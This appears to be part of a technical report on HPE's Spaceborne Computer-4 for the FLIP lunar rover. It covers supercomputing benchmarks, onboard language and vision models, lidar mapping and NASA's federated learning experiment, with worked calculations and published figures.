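The double bars denote the size of a grid or list, and ε is the relative rounding error of a 64-bit number, about 10⁻¹⁶. The left side is the ratio of the error in the answer to the error that rounding alone could cause. The run fails if this ratio is 16 or more. For n = 10,000, the check takes about 200 million operations, or 0.03% of the total.

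This check makes HPL a fairly good detector of radiation errors. A flipped bit that noticeably changes one of the numbers during the elimination will usually make the answer wrong enough to fail the check. A flip that changes only the last few digits looks like rounding and passes, but it does little harm.

### High Performance Conjugate Gradients

HPCG solves a sparse system, in which most of the numbers in A are zero. Such systems are common in engineering. To calculate how heat spreads through a block of metal, for example, an engineer divides the block into cells, and each cell's temperature depends directly only on the temperatures of its neighbours. HPCG uses a three-dimensional grid in which each point has up to 26 neighbours, so each equation has at most 27 unknowns even if the system has millions.

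Elimination would be wasteful here because it fills many of the zeros with nonzero numbers. HPCG instead starts with a guess and improves it. In each round, the program calculates how far the current guess is from satisfying the equations, chooses a direction of change that won't undo earlier progress, and moves the best distance in that direction. It starts again from the first guess after every 50 rounds until the time is up. An official result takes at least 30 minutes.

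The repetition helps detect hardware faults on the Moon. Every set of 50 rounds should end with practically the same remaining error, and HPCG checks whether it does. If one set among hundreds ends differently, something went wrong in the hardware during that set.

### Why the two scores are so far apart

The same computer typically scores far lower on HPCG than on HPL. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports the November 2026 HPL scores of the leading machines and both scores of Hangang, a new South Korean system built on an HPE Cray platform. The other HPCG scores in the table come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). One petaflops is a million billion calculations per second.

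| Machine | HPL (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan, United States | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku, Japan | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Hangang, South Korea | 342.6 | 4.29 | 1.3% |

The reason is that HPL reuses the data it loads from memory many times. With n = 10,000, it does about 6,700 operations for every number in the grid. It can load a small block into the processor's fast internal memory and work on it for a long time, so the arithmetic units rarely have to wait for more data. LineShine gets about 80% of its theoretical maximum speed this way, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

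HPCG does only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, each time it reads a number from A. It reads eight bytes for the number and usually four more for its position, so 12 bytes for two operations, or six bytes per operation. If the lunar module's memory delivers 50 gigabytes per second, HPCG can't run faster than about 8 billion operations per second, however fast the processor is. That would be 8% of the assumed HPL speed. The share is higher than for the supercomputers because a small processor's arithmetic is slower relative to its memory.

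Neither score is a good guide to how fast the module will run AI models. Both benchmarks use 64-bit numbers, while language models usually work with 16 bits or fewer. Many small graphics chips are very slow at 64-bit arithmetic, so most of HPE's HPL score may come from the processor. A third benchmark, HPL-MxP, does most of its work at lower precision and then refines the answer. El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops on it, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). That is about nine times its HPL score. HPL-MxP would suit a machine built for AI experiments, but HPE doesn't appear to have announced plans to run it on the Moon.

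### What a run on the Moon would add

A single 6.7-second HPL run would barely test the cooling. If the module draws 20 watts, the run releases 134 joules of heat, enough to warm 1.2 kilograms of aluminum by about 0.12 °C. At the assumed two degrees per watt between the chips and the radiator, the module would need nearly two hours of constant work to get within 5% of its final temperature rise. HPE would have to repeat HPL for that long, recording temperature, power and clock speed each time. It could then measure the speed the module can sustain on the Moon, which it can only predict from laboratory tests.

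Running both HPL and HPCG would help explain a slowdown. If the module halves the processor's clock speed to avoid overheating, the HPL score should fall by about half, while the HPCG score should hardly change because that benchmark spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. If both scores fell by half, the memory would probably have slowed down too.

A slower run can also save energy. At half speed and 80% of the voltage, the module would take 13.4 seconds instead of 6.7 but draw only 6.4 watts, using 86 joules instead of 134. Real savings would be smaller because the memory and drives draw power for the whole run. Still, someone planning a later rover would find a table of speed against power more useful than a record score.

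HPE will learn less about errors, because the mission is short and the module has to share the rover's power. If HPE could run HPL for one hour a day over two weeks, it would complete about 7,500 runs of the 10,000-equation problem. If all of them passed, the true failure rate would very probably be below one in 2,500 runs. But that limit is equivalent to one failure every 4.7 hours of running time, which would be very poor for a computer. The first Spaceborne Computer, which reached 1.1 trillion calculations per second on Linpack in 2017, had well over a year to collect its results.

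HPE could catch more flipped bits by choosing a larger n, because the run would occupy more memory for longer. If the module has error-correcting memory, HPE would learn even more from the memory's count of corrected errors, because that count continues whenever the computer is on.

Drift over months is the hardest effect to measure. Follett expects FLIP to work for one lunar day, or about two weeks of sunlight, while ServerNews refers to a year-long mission. In two weeks, the chips would absorb far too little radiation to age measurably. Even over a year, ageing might not lower the score, because a processor runs at its clock speed until it starts producing errors. Ageing would be more likely to increase power draw.

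Dust could have an effect much sooner. If the module got a few degrees hotter each day while running the same benchmark, with the rover at the same angle to the Sun, the likely cause would be dust on the radiator. Astrolab could use that information for its later rovers even if it had no use for the benchmark score.

### The comparison with a module on Earth

Suppose HPE reports that the module ran HPL 10% slower on the Moon than before launch. The cause could be heat, a loose joint, damage during the landing or different software settings. HPE can separate these explanations by running the same programs, with the same n and the same random numbers, in several places:

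| Comparison | What a difference would point to |
|---|---|
| The flight module and an identical one, side by side before launch | Normal variation between two copies |
| The flight module before launch and after landing, at the same temperature | Damage during the trip |
| The flight module on the Moon and its twin in a vacuum chamber, at the same temperature and power | Radiation or another effect that the chamber doesn't reproduce |
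| The flight module early and late in the mission | Dust or wear |

The vacuum chamber is important because air would cool a twin on a desk, and HPE could then easily mistake an ordinary effect of heat for an effect of the Moon. A second twin would also help, because two chips of the same model can differ by a few percent in the power they draw.

HPE has made comparisons like this before. The first mission's goal was to verify correct operation in orbit and "to capture the parameters under which this occurs" (Fernandez, 2023, *Storage in Space Enables and Accelerates*). Follett recalls in HPE's podcast that NASA found no difference in performance between the orbiting computer and its duplicate in Wisconsin.

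NASA's tests of small processors on Spaceborne Computer-2 are an even closer model. According to slides from JPL, its team first ran the programs in its own laboratory. HPE then tried them on a ground testbed and a copy of the flight system before running them on the station. The programs included matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of an HPL run. A separate test program loaded each experiment, collected the results and restarted the small processor if it stopped responding. HPE could use the same arrangement on the Moon. A benchmark's output is only a few kilobytes, so the slow radio link shouldn't limit the number of results sent back.

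HPE doesn't appear to have announced a twin for Spaceborne Computer-4, but it probably has the parts for one. HPE had delivered the flight module to Astrolab by February 2026, and ServeTheHome handled another module in June, though that one may have been a display unit without working chips. A second module would cost very little compared with sending one to the Moon, so it would be surprising if HPE had none. It is less certain that HPE will publish a comparison of the two modules.

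### Whether it is a supercomputer

"Supercomputer" has no fixed definition, but it generally means one of the fastest machines of its time, usually judged by the Top500 list. In November 2026, the slowest machine on the list scored 2.857 petaflops on the HPL benchmark, according to 翁, up from 2.662 in June. If Spaceborne Computer-4 performs 100 billion calculations per second, which is a guess, it would have to be about 28,600 times faster to qualify. Even if that guess is ten times too low, the computer would have to be almost 3,000 times faster.

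No computer on FLIP could come close to making the list. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, according to Meuer and colleagues, which works out to about 52 billion calculations per second per watt. A machine with the same efficiency would need 55 kilowatts to reach last place. On the Moon, powering it would take about 135 square metres of solar panel facing the Sun, and cooling it would take about 140 square metres of radiator at 27 °C.

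A module with the assumed speed would have topped the first Top500 list, in June 1993, when the fastest computer scored 59.7 billion calculations per second. It would have dropped off the list in 2002. The same is true of many laptops and phones, so a high rank on an old list doesn't make the module a supercomputer.

Gohd (2026), in *A supercomputer is about to launch to the moon*, and Leong both call the module a supercomputer in their headlines. Astrolab's Jaret Matthews also called it one at a press event on October 14, according to IT之家's *人类首次！超级计算机将登陆月球，还要跑AI实验* (2026). HPE's program page is more careful and accurately describes it as "an advanced compute module". HPE's claim that the module will run supercomputing benchmarks is also accurate, because HPL and HPCG can run on almost any computer.

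According to ServerNews, The Register remarked that HPE and Astrolab could make the first Top500 submission from another celestial body. They could submit a score, but for the same reason it wouldn't get the module onto the list, so the remark is best taken as a joke.

### Which of the claimed firsts hold up

HPE's claim to the first high-performance computing benchmarks on the lunar surface is very probably true, since there appears to be no record of an earlier mission running HPL or HPCG there. The claim is narrow, though, because an earlier lander's computer could have run a small Linpack problem, but nobody else had much reason to try.

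Computers have worked on the Moon since Apollo 11 landed with one in 1969, but several recent projects are more like HPE's. RadPC, an experimental computer from Montana State University, operated there for 14 days in 2025 aboard Firefly's Blue Ghost 1. Like HPE, its designers used ordinary components and expected faults. According to Aerospace America, spare hardware keeps RadPC running while it takes damaged circuits offline and reconfigures them. Brock LaMeres, the project's leader, now wants to fly a version that does "a real task for a mission". HPE's test would therefore not be the first of unhardened computing on the Moon, although its module should be much faster than RadPC.

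Lonestar, a Florida company that wants to store backup copies of data on the Moon, came close to operating a data center there. In February 2025 it sent a small payload named Freedom on the IM-2 lander, with eight terabytes of solid-state storage and a low-power processor. Lonestar reported successful tests of storage and processing on the way to the Moon. The lander then toppled over, so Freedom had little or no chance to work on the surface. Freedom had eight times the storage of HPE's module but was meant to store files rather than do heavy calculations.

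Matthews also claimed at the October event that the module will be the first graphics processor on the Moon and will run the first AI experiments there. The first claim is plausible but hard to check, since many small processors include a graphics unit and the builders of lunar landers don't always list their chips. The phone chip in the Ingenuity helicopter, which reached Mars in 2021, included a graphics unit.

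The claim about AI depends on what counts as AI. In January 2024, Japan's LEV-2 rover photographed the SLIM lander and used image-processing software to choose which pictures to send, without instructions from Earth. Most engineers would probably not call that AI, because the software didn't use a large trained model. The Canadian company Mission Control had a stronger candidate, a neural network to classify the terrain in pictures from the Rashid rover, but it was lost in the 2023 crash. If HPE's image tests work, they may well be the first use of a modern neural network on the lunar surface.

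Satellites have carried much more powerful computers than HPE's module. Starcloud-1, the satellite with the Nvidia H100, weighs about 60 kilograms. Its chip can do tens of trillions of 64-bit calculations per second, hundreds of times the speed assumed here for HPE's module. In May 2025, China launched 12 satellites, each rated at up to 744 trillion operations per second. That rating is for low-precision arithmetic, so it can't be compared with an HPL score, but these satellites are also far more powerful than anything HPE could fit into 1.2 kilograms.

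## Language models, images and lidar on the rover

Neither HPE nor NASA appears to have named the AI models that will run on the module. *Media Monitor* (2026), another summary of MIT Technology Review's article, calls the language models "custom-built". That probably means engineers adapted existing models, as Booz Allen and Meta did for Space Llama, because training new ones would cost far more.

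HPE says the language models will "deliver insights, analyze visual data, and support autonomous monitoring" (*HPE is taking AI to the moon*). A text-only model can't analyze pictures, so either one of the models accepts images or a separate program first describes the pictures in words. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *NASA and IBM made an AI model for exploring the Moon* that NASA also has an AI model of the Moon, made with IBM for the Artemis era. It might suit the image tests, but nobody appears to have connected it with this flight.

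### Finding an answer in stored documents

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which is unlikely to include the manual for a new rover. If asked about the rover, it may make up a plausible answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces this problem by adding relevant passages from documents to the question.

Suppose an operator asks: "The left rear wheel motor is drawing 6 amps. Can the rover keep driving?" In outline, the system works like this:

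1. Before launch, engineers cut the documents into passages of perhaps 250 words.
2. A small AI model, the embedding model, turns each passage into a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When the question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a list of the same length.
4. The software compares the question's list, q, with each passage's list, p, by calculating q·p / (‖q‖‖p‖). The result is close to 1 if the meanings are similar and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
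5. The software puts the best few passages into a prompt, together with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages.
6. The language model writes the answer and names the passages it used.

The search might give these results (the passages and scores are invented):

| Passage | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Wheel motors: stop if the current stays above 5 amps for 10 seconds | 0.83 |
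| Wheel motors: soil in the gearbox or cold grease can raise the current | 0.78 |
| Solar panel motor: stop if the current exceeds 8 amps | 0.74 |
| How to restart the radio | 0.15 |

With the first three passages, a good answer would be: "No. Stop if the current has been above 5 amps for 10 seconds. Soil in the gearbox or cold grease may be the cause." But the third passage is about the wrong motor. If the model mixed up the two limits, it would answer that 6 amps is below the 8-amp limit and the rover can drive on. That answer would look just as convincing and would cite a real page.

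The search can also miss the right passage. Searching by meaning helps, because the manual may use the term "actuator overcurrent" where the operator says that a motor is drawing too many amps. This is presumably what ServerNews means by the "semantic" abilities of NASA's model. The documents could also be out of date or lack the answer. The model's response should then state this, but small models often produce a guess instead.

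It makes sense to test the search and the answers separately, so engineers can see which part is weaker. If the search finds the right passage 95% of the time and the model then answers correctly 90% of the time, about 86% of the answers will be right, and the model is the weaker part.

According to Fišer's *HPE pošle výkonný počítač na Měsíc. Bude tam provozovat umělou inteligenci*, NASA wants to find out whether such a language model could make work easier for astronauts and others on later missions. FLIP carries no crew who would need a manual, so on this flight the questions will have to come from Earth or from a list stored in advance. Mission control could look up the same answers in its own copy of the documents.

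Engineers could do most of this test on Earth, because the same model with the same documents, question and settings should give the same answer in Hawthorne as on the Moon. They can measure its accuracy with thousands of questions before launch. The lunar run mainly adds a check on the hardware, as the benchmarks do.

### What limits a language model on a small computer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed usually limits how fast the model generates text.

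A model with 3 billion parameters, each stored in 4 bits, takes up 1.5 gigabytes. If the memory delivers 60 gigabytes per second, the computer can read the whole model 60 / 1.5 = 40 times per second, and so generate at most 40 tokens per second. At the 50 gigabytes per second assumed for the HPCG benchmark, the limit would be 33 tokens per second. In English, 40 tokens are about 30 words, so at the higher rate a 100-word answer would take a little over three seconds.

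The same calculation for other sizes shows why HPE can't simply use a bigger model:

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Ceiling, tokens per second | Memory at 16 bits | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB | 120 | 2 GB | 30 |
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 40 | 6 GB | 10 |
| 11 billion | 5.5 GB | 11 | 22 GB | 2.7 |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 1.7 | 140 GB | 0.4 |

Space Llama probably has at least 11 billion parameters. A model of that size, stored at 4 bits per parameter, might fit in the lunar module if the module has enough working memory.

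Language models usually come with 16 bits per parameter. Quantizing a model to 4 bits means rounding each parameter to one of only 16 possible values. Groups of parameters share a scale factor that keeps the rounding errors small, and these factors add perhaps a tenth to the file size. The quantized model is usually slightly less accurate. Small models retain fewer facts from training than large ones, which is a good reason to combine them with document search.

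Before the model can write anything, it has to process the prompt. Three passages of 250 words are about 1,000 tokens. The computer can process them together, so it doesn't need to read the parameters again for each one, and the limit is now its speed of calculation. Each token takes about two operations per parameter:

2 × 3 billion × 1,000 = 6 trillion operations

If the graphics chip performs a trillion low-precision operations per second, which is a guess, this takes six seconds, nearly twice as long as writing the answer. Searching the documents takes almost no time, because even 20,000 passages, each represented by 384 numbers, need only about 15 million operations.

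If the module halved its chips' clock speed to avoid overheating but memory speed stayed the same, processing the prompt would take 12 seconds instead of six, while writing the response would hardly slow down.

These are best cases. Other programs also use the memory, and HPE's monitoring software runs on the processor's spare capacity, according to ServerNews. Similar competition probably explains why replies took ten minutes in Mousist's trials on the space station.

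### Images

Tom's Hardware lists "vision inference" as a separate test from the language models. In such a test, a neural network processes a picture and might output a label for the whole picture, a box around each rock or a terrain type for every pixel. The network can miss a rock, detect one that isn't there or mark a rock's edge in the wrong place.

A specialized network needs much less computation than a language model that accepts images. A small object detector needs roughly 10 billion operations for a picture 640 pixels wide, which takes about a hundredth of a second at the assumed speed. A typical image-reading language model shrinks the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 squares, which it treats much like tokens. If the model has 3 billion parameters, processing those squares takes about 3.5 trillion operations, or 3.5 seconds.

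Shrinking the picture also removes detail. In a five-megapixel picture 2,560 pixels wide, a rock 20 pixels across would shrink to less than three pixels. The model could instead process the picture in 48 full-resolution pieces, but that would take nearly three minutes. HPE would probably do better to use a small detector to find the rocks and the language model only to describe them.

Norm Follett's plan to compare successive pictures and report what has changed is prone to false alarms. Suppose one in 100 pairs of pictures contains a real change, and the program catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the unchanged pairs. Out of 1,000 pairs, it would report about 10 real changes and 50 false ones. Sending only those 60 pairs would still save a lot of bandwidth, but the reports would be a poor basis for automatic decisions.

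The host of HPE's podcast suggested that the computer might report whether water or what type of rock is in view, and Follett called that a good example. Colour pictures can help distinguish rocks, but finding water ice mixed into the soil usually takes other instruments, such as an infrared or neutron spectrometer.

### Low Sun and long shadows

Under the low polar Sun, even a rock 20 centimetres high casts a shadow at least 1.8 metres long, so much of the dark area in a picture will be shadow. The Moon has no air to scatter light into shadows, so they can look like holes or hide real ones.

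When the Sun is 6.5° high, ground that tilts 5° toward it gets 7.6 times as much light as ground that tilts 5° away. With the Sun at 45°, it would get only 19% more. A network that has learned to recognize materials by their brightness could easily mistake a gentle slope for a different kind of soil.

The shadows also move, because the Sun travels about half a degree per hour along the horizon. The tip of a one-metre boulder's shadow shifts by about eight centimetres per hour, or almost two metres per day. A program that only compared pixels would report a change every time. To avoid this, it would need to predict the shadows or compare only pictures taken a few minutes apart. It would also have to correct for the rover's movement.

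Intuitive Machines blamed IM-2's fall on unreliable altitude readings and on the long shadows and dim light, which made it harder for the lander's cameras to recognize craters. Its engineers had known about the polar light in advance but still had problems with it.

Researchers at JPL trained a network on labelled pictures from NASA's Mars rovers, and it classified the terrain correctly in more than 96% of cases, though in easier conditions than those on the Moon. HPE should report how many rocks its software misses as well as its overall accuracy, because most of a typical picture is ordinary ground. If large rocks cover 2% of the pixels, a network that misses every one of them can still score 98%.

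A Stanford University team won NASA's Lunar Autonomy Challenge in 2025 with software that used cameras to track a rover's position to within centimetres. The rover and the lunar landscape were simulated, so the team knew the rover's exact position at every moment and could measure the software's error. FLIP's engineers will not have exact positions to compare against on the real Moon.

Software can also brighten shadows. In 2021, Valentin Bickel and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from orbital pictures of craters the Sun never reaches, and made out features as small as three metres. They had no sunlit pictures of those places, so they couldn't check every detail directly. A brightened picture from FLIP would have the same limitation, though the rover's lidar could provide a check.

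### From laser points to a map of obstacles

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works equally well in shadow. It measures how long a laser pulse takes to return and multiplies half that time by the speed of light. A pulse that returns after 67 billionths of a second has hit something ten metres away. The software can then turn the measurements into a map:

1. It combines each distance with the direction of the laser beam to get a point in three dimensions.
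2. It corrects the points for the rover's tilt and position, so that scans from different places line up.
3. It divides the ground into a grid and calculates a height for each square.
4. It fits a flat surface to each small area and calculates the slope.
5. It marks slopes that are too steep and steps that are too high for the wheels.

Suppose five neighbouring squares have heights of 0, 1, 3, 24 and 25 centimetres. The jump of 21 centimetres between the third and fourth is probably the side of a rock. If the rover can climb only 20 centimetres, the software marks the spot as an obstacle.

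Small height errors affect slope estimates most over short distances. If one height is wrong by two centimetres, the slope between two squares ten centimetres apart is wrong by about 11°, but the slope over a full metre is wrong by only about 1°. Averaging over a larger area gives a more reliable slope but hides small rocks, so the software needs to calculate slopes and steps separately.

Distance is a bigger limitation. If the lidar sits 1.5 metres above the ground and its beams are 0.2° apart vertically, they strike level ground about six centimetres apart at five metres from the rover and about 93 centimetres apart at 20 metres. At 20 metres, most squares of a ten-centimetre grid therefore contain no points. The software has to estimate the missing heights or, better, leave those squares blank until the rover gets closer.

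Holes are especially hard to measure. A beam that just clears the near edge of a hole 20 metres away drops only 7.5 centimetres over the next metre. If the hole is a metre wide, the lidar measures only the top 7.5 centimetres of the far wall, whether the hole is 10 centimetres or 2 metres deep.

If the wheels slip and the rover's estimated position is wrong by half a metre, one rock may appear twice on the map. Software can often correct this by matching the shapes in overlapping scans, but smooth ground has few shapes to match.

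Most of this processing is geometry and needs no AI. One minute of scanning at the rate assumed earlier produces 18 million points. At 100 operations per point, that is 1.8 billion operations, which even a slow processor can do in seconds. An engineer can also trace each marked obstacle back to the points that produced it, which is much harder with a neural network's output.

AI could help recognize larger shapes in the finished map. In 2018, Ari Silburt and colleagues at the University of Toronto trained a network to find craters in elevation maps of the Moon. It found 92% of the craters that people had marked, as well as many they hadn't. The team checked 361 of the additional finds and estimated that 11% were false. Elevation maps don't change with the position of the Sun, but these were made from orbit and showed craters kilometres wide, so the result is weak evidence that a network could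 recognize rocks in front of a wheel.

Combining the two sensors would probably work better than using either alone. If a camera picture shows a dark patch and the lidar shows level ground there, the patch is a shadow. The finished map could also help people find level ground for landing pads or buildings, which may be what HPE means by "infrastructure development".

### The AI services container

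HPE says the container will demonstrate "reliable deployment of scalable AI service applications". A service is a program that waits for requests from other programs. The image service, for example, might receive a picture over the module's internal network and return a list of rocks. If the container also holds the model file, a version of the container that works on a copy of the module on Earth should also work on the Moon.

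A service is normally called "scalable" if a data center can start more copies of it when demand rises. The module has little room to do this because it has one small graphics chip and a fixed amount of memory. Two copies of the 3-billion-parameter model would need three gigabytes unless they shared the file, and both would compete for the same memory bandwidth. Testing whether several different services can run without crashing each other will be more informative.

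The radio link limits how quickly engineers can update the model. At 350 kilobits per second, sending a new 1.5-gigabyte model would take about nine and a half hours, or nine and a half days if the link were used for one hour a day. Engineers could instead send an adapter, a small file of adjustments to the existing model. A 20-megabyte adapter would take under eight minutes. They would still have to keep the old version on board, because a faulty update could otherwise end the experiment.

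A container can limit how much memory its program uses and restart the program after a crash, but it can't repair faulty hardware or make an AI model's answers more accurate. A fair test of HPE's claim would record how many requests the services completed, how often they restarted and whether an update succeeded.

### Almenar's objection

Roser Almenar, a space law researcher quoted in *Media Monitor*, warns of misleading output and of small errors with serious consequences. The mistaken motor limit above is an example of both, since an operator who trusted it might burn out a motor that nobody can replace.

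The safeguards HPE has announced mostly protect against hardware faults, through software hardening and mirrored drives, and against attackers, through the secure link and Deloitte's intrusion detection. A model can still give a wrong answer on a computer that is working properly, and none of these measures would detect the error.

Document search partly addresses the objection, because an operator can read the cited passage. This works only if people check the passage, and it doesn't help with images. To check an image result, the team could compare the output with lidar measurements or request the original picture. Ordinary software could also enforce fixed limits, such as stopping a motor that draws more than 5 amps, whatever the language model recommends.

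Almenar's objection carries less weight for this flight than for later ones, because the models most likely won't steer FLIP and a wrong answer would mainly spoil an experiment. According to IT之家, the first goal is to find out whether the hardware works in the extreme conditions at the pole. But a successful hardware test could give people too much confidence in the models' answers. Responding to 1,000 questions without crashing would be good evidence that the computer works, but somebody would still have to check how many of the responses were right.

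### How NASA used AI to plan drives on Mars

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's JPL used Anthropic's AI model Claude to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. The model ran on Earth, and people checked its plans. It used orbital pictures and slope data to identify bedrock, boulders and sand ripples and to lay out waypoints for the rover to follow.

The engineers then tested the commands in a simulation of the rover, which checked more than 500,000 variables. They also compared the plan with pictures Perseverance had taken from the ground. The pictures showed sand ripples beside a narrow passage more clearly, so the engineers adjusted the route. Perseverance drove 210 metres on December 8 and 246 metres two days later.

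Two drives are far too few to estimate how often such a plan would be dangerous, especially since people corrected this one. They show a practical way to use a model that sometimes makes mistakes. The engineers had independent information, a simulator and enough time to use both. The model could also be much larger than one that would fit on FLIP, because it ran in a data center.

Astrolab could do the same for FLIP, and the shorter signal delay would make it easier than on Mars. If the radio link were too slow for the raw lidar data, the module could make the height map, propose a route and send both to Hawthorne. A list of 20 waypoints would add less than a kilobyte to the half-megabyte map. A driver could then compare the route with the map and a camera picture before the rover moved.

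## Federated learning and intrusion detection

The two remaining announced experiments are NASA's FLUID, which is to train AI models on Earth, on the space station and on the Moon, and Deloitte's intrusion detection system, Silent Shield. Earlier versions of both have run in orbit. NASA's researchers have described their method in a technical paper, while most information about Silent Shield comes from Deloitte's publicity.

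### Earlier runs on the station

NASA developed its federated learning for medical research rather than for rovers. There are so few astronauts that they can be identified from medical data even without their names, and large data sets take a long time to send. Federated learning leaves the data in place. *Computational and Modeling*, a web page by NASA's space biosciences researchers, traces the approach to a 2021 team that NASA and Intel jointly funded. The team combined models from institutions such as NASA and the Mayo Clinic without moving their data, according to *OpenFL*, a paper on the software the team used.

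By 2022 researchers had tried federated learning on the station. *Using Federated Learning to Overcome Data Gravity in Space*, a conference talk by Casaletto, Mackintosh and colleagues, describes how they used a Spaceborne Computer to study how radiation affects blood flow in the heart. All the data came from Earth, and the team copied half to the station, so the run tested the method over a long distance but not with data collected in space.

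*Bridging Earth and Space* describes a better-documented run from March 15, 2024. Cowing (2025) reprints the paper's abstract and introduction in *Expanding Space Exploration Training Offworld*. The researchers trained classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, on real biomedical data and on artificial data. The name FLUID appears in one of the paper's captions, so the lunar experiment most likely extends this work to a third site.

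The station's computer couldn't connect directly to the coordinating computer on Earth. A small program on the station's side wrote the model to a file, which went to an HPE computer on the ground and then to one at NASA. Another program read the file and passed the model to the coordinator. This arrangement should suit the Moon, because a file can wait for the next communication window, whereas an ordinary network connection would time out. The abstract is evidence that the exchange works, but it gives no accuracy figures to show how good the resulting models are.

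### One round of training

McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the standard method, federated averaging, in 2016, according to *IoT Authentication in Federated Learning*. It works like this:

1. The coordinator sends every site the same starting model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each site sends back the changes to the model's parameters and the number of examples it used.
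4. The coordinator averages the changes, giving more weight to sites with more data, and adds the average to the old model.
5. The coordinator sends out the new model, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

For three sites, the formula for each parameter is:

w′ = w + (n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ + n₃d₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here w is the old value, w′ is the new one, n is a site's number of examples and d is the change the site calculated. In the 2024 run the sites sent whole models instead of changes, which gives the same result because all the sites start from the same values.

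Suppose a parameter has the value 0.500 and the sites report these invented figures:

| Site | Examples | Weight | Change | Weight × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 8,000 | 80% | +0.04 | +0.032 |
| Space station | 1,500 | 15% | −0.04 | −0.006 |
| Moon | 500 | 5% | +0.40 | +0.020 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | | +0.046 |

The new value is 0.546. The lunar data alone would have moved it to 0.900, but the Moon has too few examples to influence the result much. If the coordinator gave all three sites equal weight, the new value would be 0.633. The introduction that Cowing reprints lists weighted averages, unweighted averages and medians as options, and NASA doesn't appear to have said which it will use on this flight.

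### How much data the exchange saves

Changes to a model with one million parameters take up four megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Sending them takes about 91 seconds at 350 kilobits per second, the rate in HPE's space station example. Sending the new model back takes just as long if the link is equally fast in both directions, so each round needs about three minutes of link time. Sending the raw points from one minute of lidar scanning would take nearly two hours.

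But training takes many rounds. Over 50 rounds, the computer on the Moon would send 200 megabytes of model changes, as much data as 200 compressed camera pictures. If FLUID trained on fewer lunar pictures than that, sending the pictures to Earth would use less bandwidth, and people could look at them too. Federated learning saves bandwidth only when the local data set is large compared with the model. Its other advantage, privacy, hardly matters on a rover without a crew.

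The link is also too slow for exchanging large models. A language model with 3 billion parameters takes up six gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and sending it once would take 38 hours. With an hour of link time per day, that would take 38 days, longer than the planned two weeks. FLUID will need to use a small model or exchange only a small adapter for a larger one.

Neither NASA nor HPE appears to have said what the three models will learn. Tom's Hardware reports only that they train on data from Earth, the station and the Moon. Choosing a task is hard because all three sites must share it, and the station, for example, has no rocks to classify. The models could predict computer faults, since every site has a computer. Classifiers also usually learn from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, and labelling is difficult if the data never leave the Moon. NASA could avoid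 this problem by giving the module data prepared on Earth, as in the 2022 run, but then FLUID would mainly test the communication.

### When the sites' data differ

Averaging models that work well locally can produce a model that works badly. Suppose a program marks part of a picture as shadow if its brightness, on a scale from 0 to 100, is below a certain threshold. On Earth, the air scatters light into shadows, so shadows might have a brightness of 30 and sunlit ground a brightness of 70. A threshold of 50 separates them well. In the low Sun at the lunar pole, shadows might be close to 0 and dimly lit slopes 10, so the best threshold is 5. If the Moon has 5% of the weight and the best threshold at the other sites is 50, the average is about 48, and the program would mark every dimly lit slope on the Moon as shadow.

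Svoboda, Mittone and colleagues found a related problem in *A Federated Distributed Learning Benchmark for solar wind speed forecasting*, where they trained models on ultraviolet images of the Sun. When they spread the data thinly across the sites, the sites' models failed to converge on a single solution. A common remedy is to share most of the model but let each site keep a few parameters of its own, such as the threshold in the shadow example.

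The closest test to federated learning on the Moon comes from Mission Control, the Canadian company whose earlier terrain classifier was lost with the Rashid rover. *Federated Learning on Edge Devices in a Lunar Analogue Environment* (2026) describes how the company's engineers trained a new classifier across several rovers and other computers at a Moon-like test site on Earth. The data on those machines was presumably much more alike than the data at FLUID's three sites will be.

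### Gaps in contact

Short communication windows could limit FLUID more than the link's speed does. An hour at 350 kilobits per second is enough for almost 20 rounds of the four-megabyte model. But if the module gets one window per day and training takes longer than the window, it can complete only one round per day, or 14 in two weeks. Federated training often takes dozens or hundreds of rounds.

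The coordinator could wait for the Moon each time, but that would delay the other two sites. If it went ahead without the Moon, the lunar changes would be out of date when they arrived. For example, the module might start from the round 10 model and send its changes when Earth and the station had reached round 15, so the changes would apply to a model that had since been replaced. *Staleness-Control Semi-Asynchronous Satellite Federated Learning via Flexible Aggregation* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that gaps in contact and differences between the sites' data make outdated changes more common and more harmful.

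A coordinator can give old updates less weight. One rule divides an update's weight by one plus its age in rounds, so an update five rounds old would count for a sixth of its usual weight. In the three-site example, this would cut the Moon's share from 5% to less than 1%. The rule protects the shared model but almost excludes the Moon, the site that makes the experiment interesting.

Simulations of satellite networks give more encouraging results. *Bringing Federated Learning to Space* (2025) tested 768 arrangements of satellites and ground stations and found that adapted methods worked with up to 100 satellites and came close to the accuracy of training on all the data in one place. Better scheduling and cooperation within groups of satellites made training up to nine times as fast, cutting it from months to days. FLUID can use better scheduling but can't form such groups, because it has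 only one computer at each site.

Pure federated learning may not be the best choice even for satellites. *OrbitalBrain*, a Microsoft project, divides power and bandwidth among moving data, training locally and combining models. In its developers' evaluation, it reached a given accuracy 1.5 to 12.4 times as fast as ground-based or federated methods, and its final accuracy was always higher. That suggests NASA should consider sending some lunar data to Earth along with the model changes.

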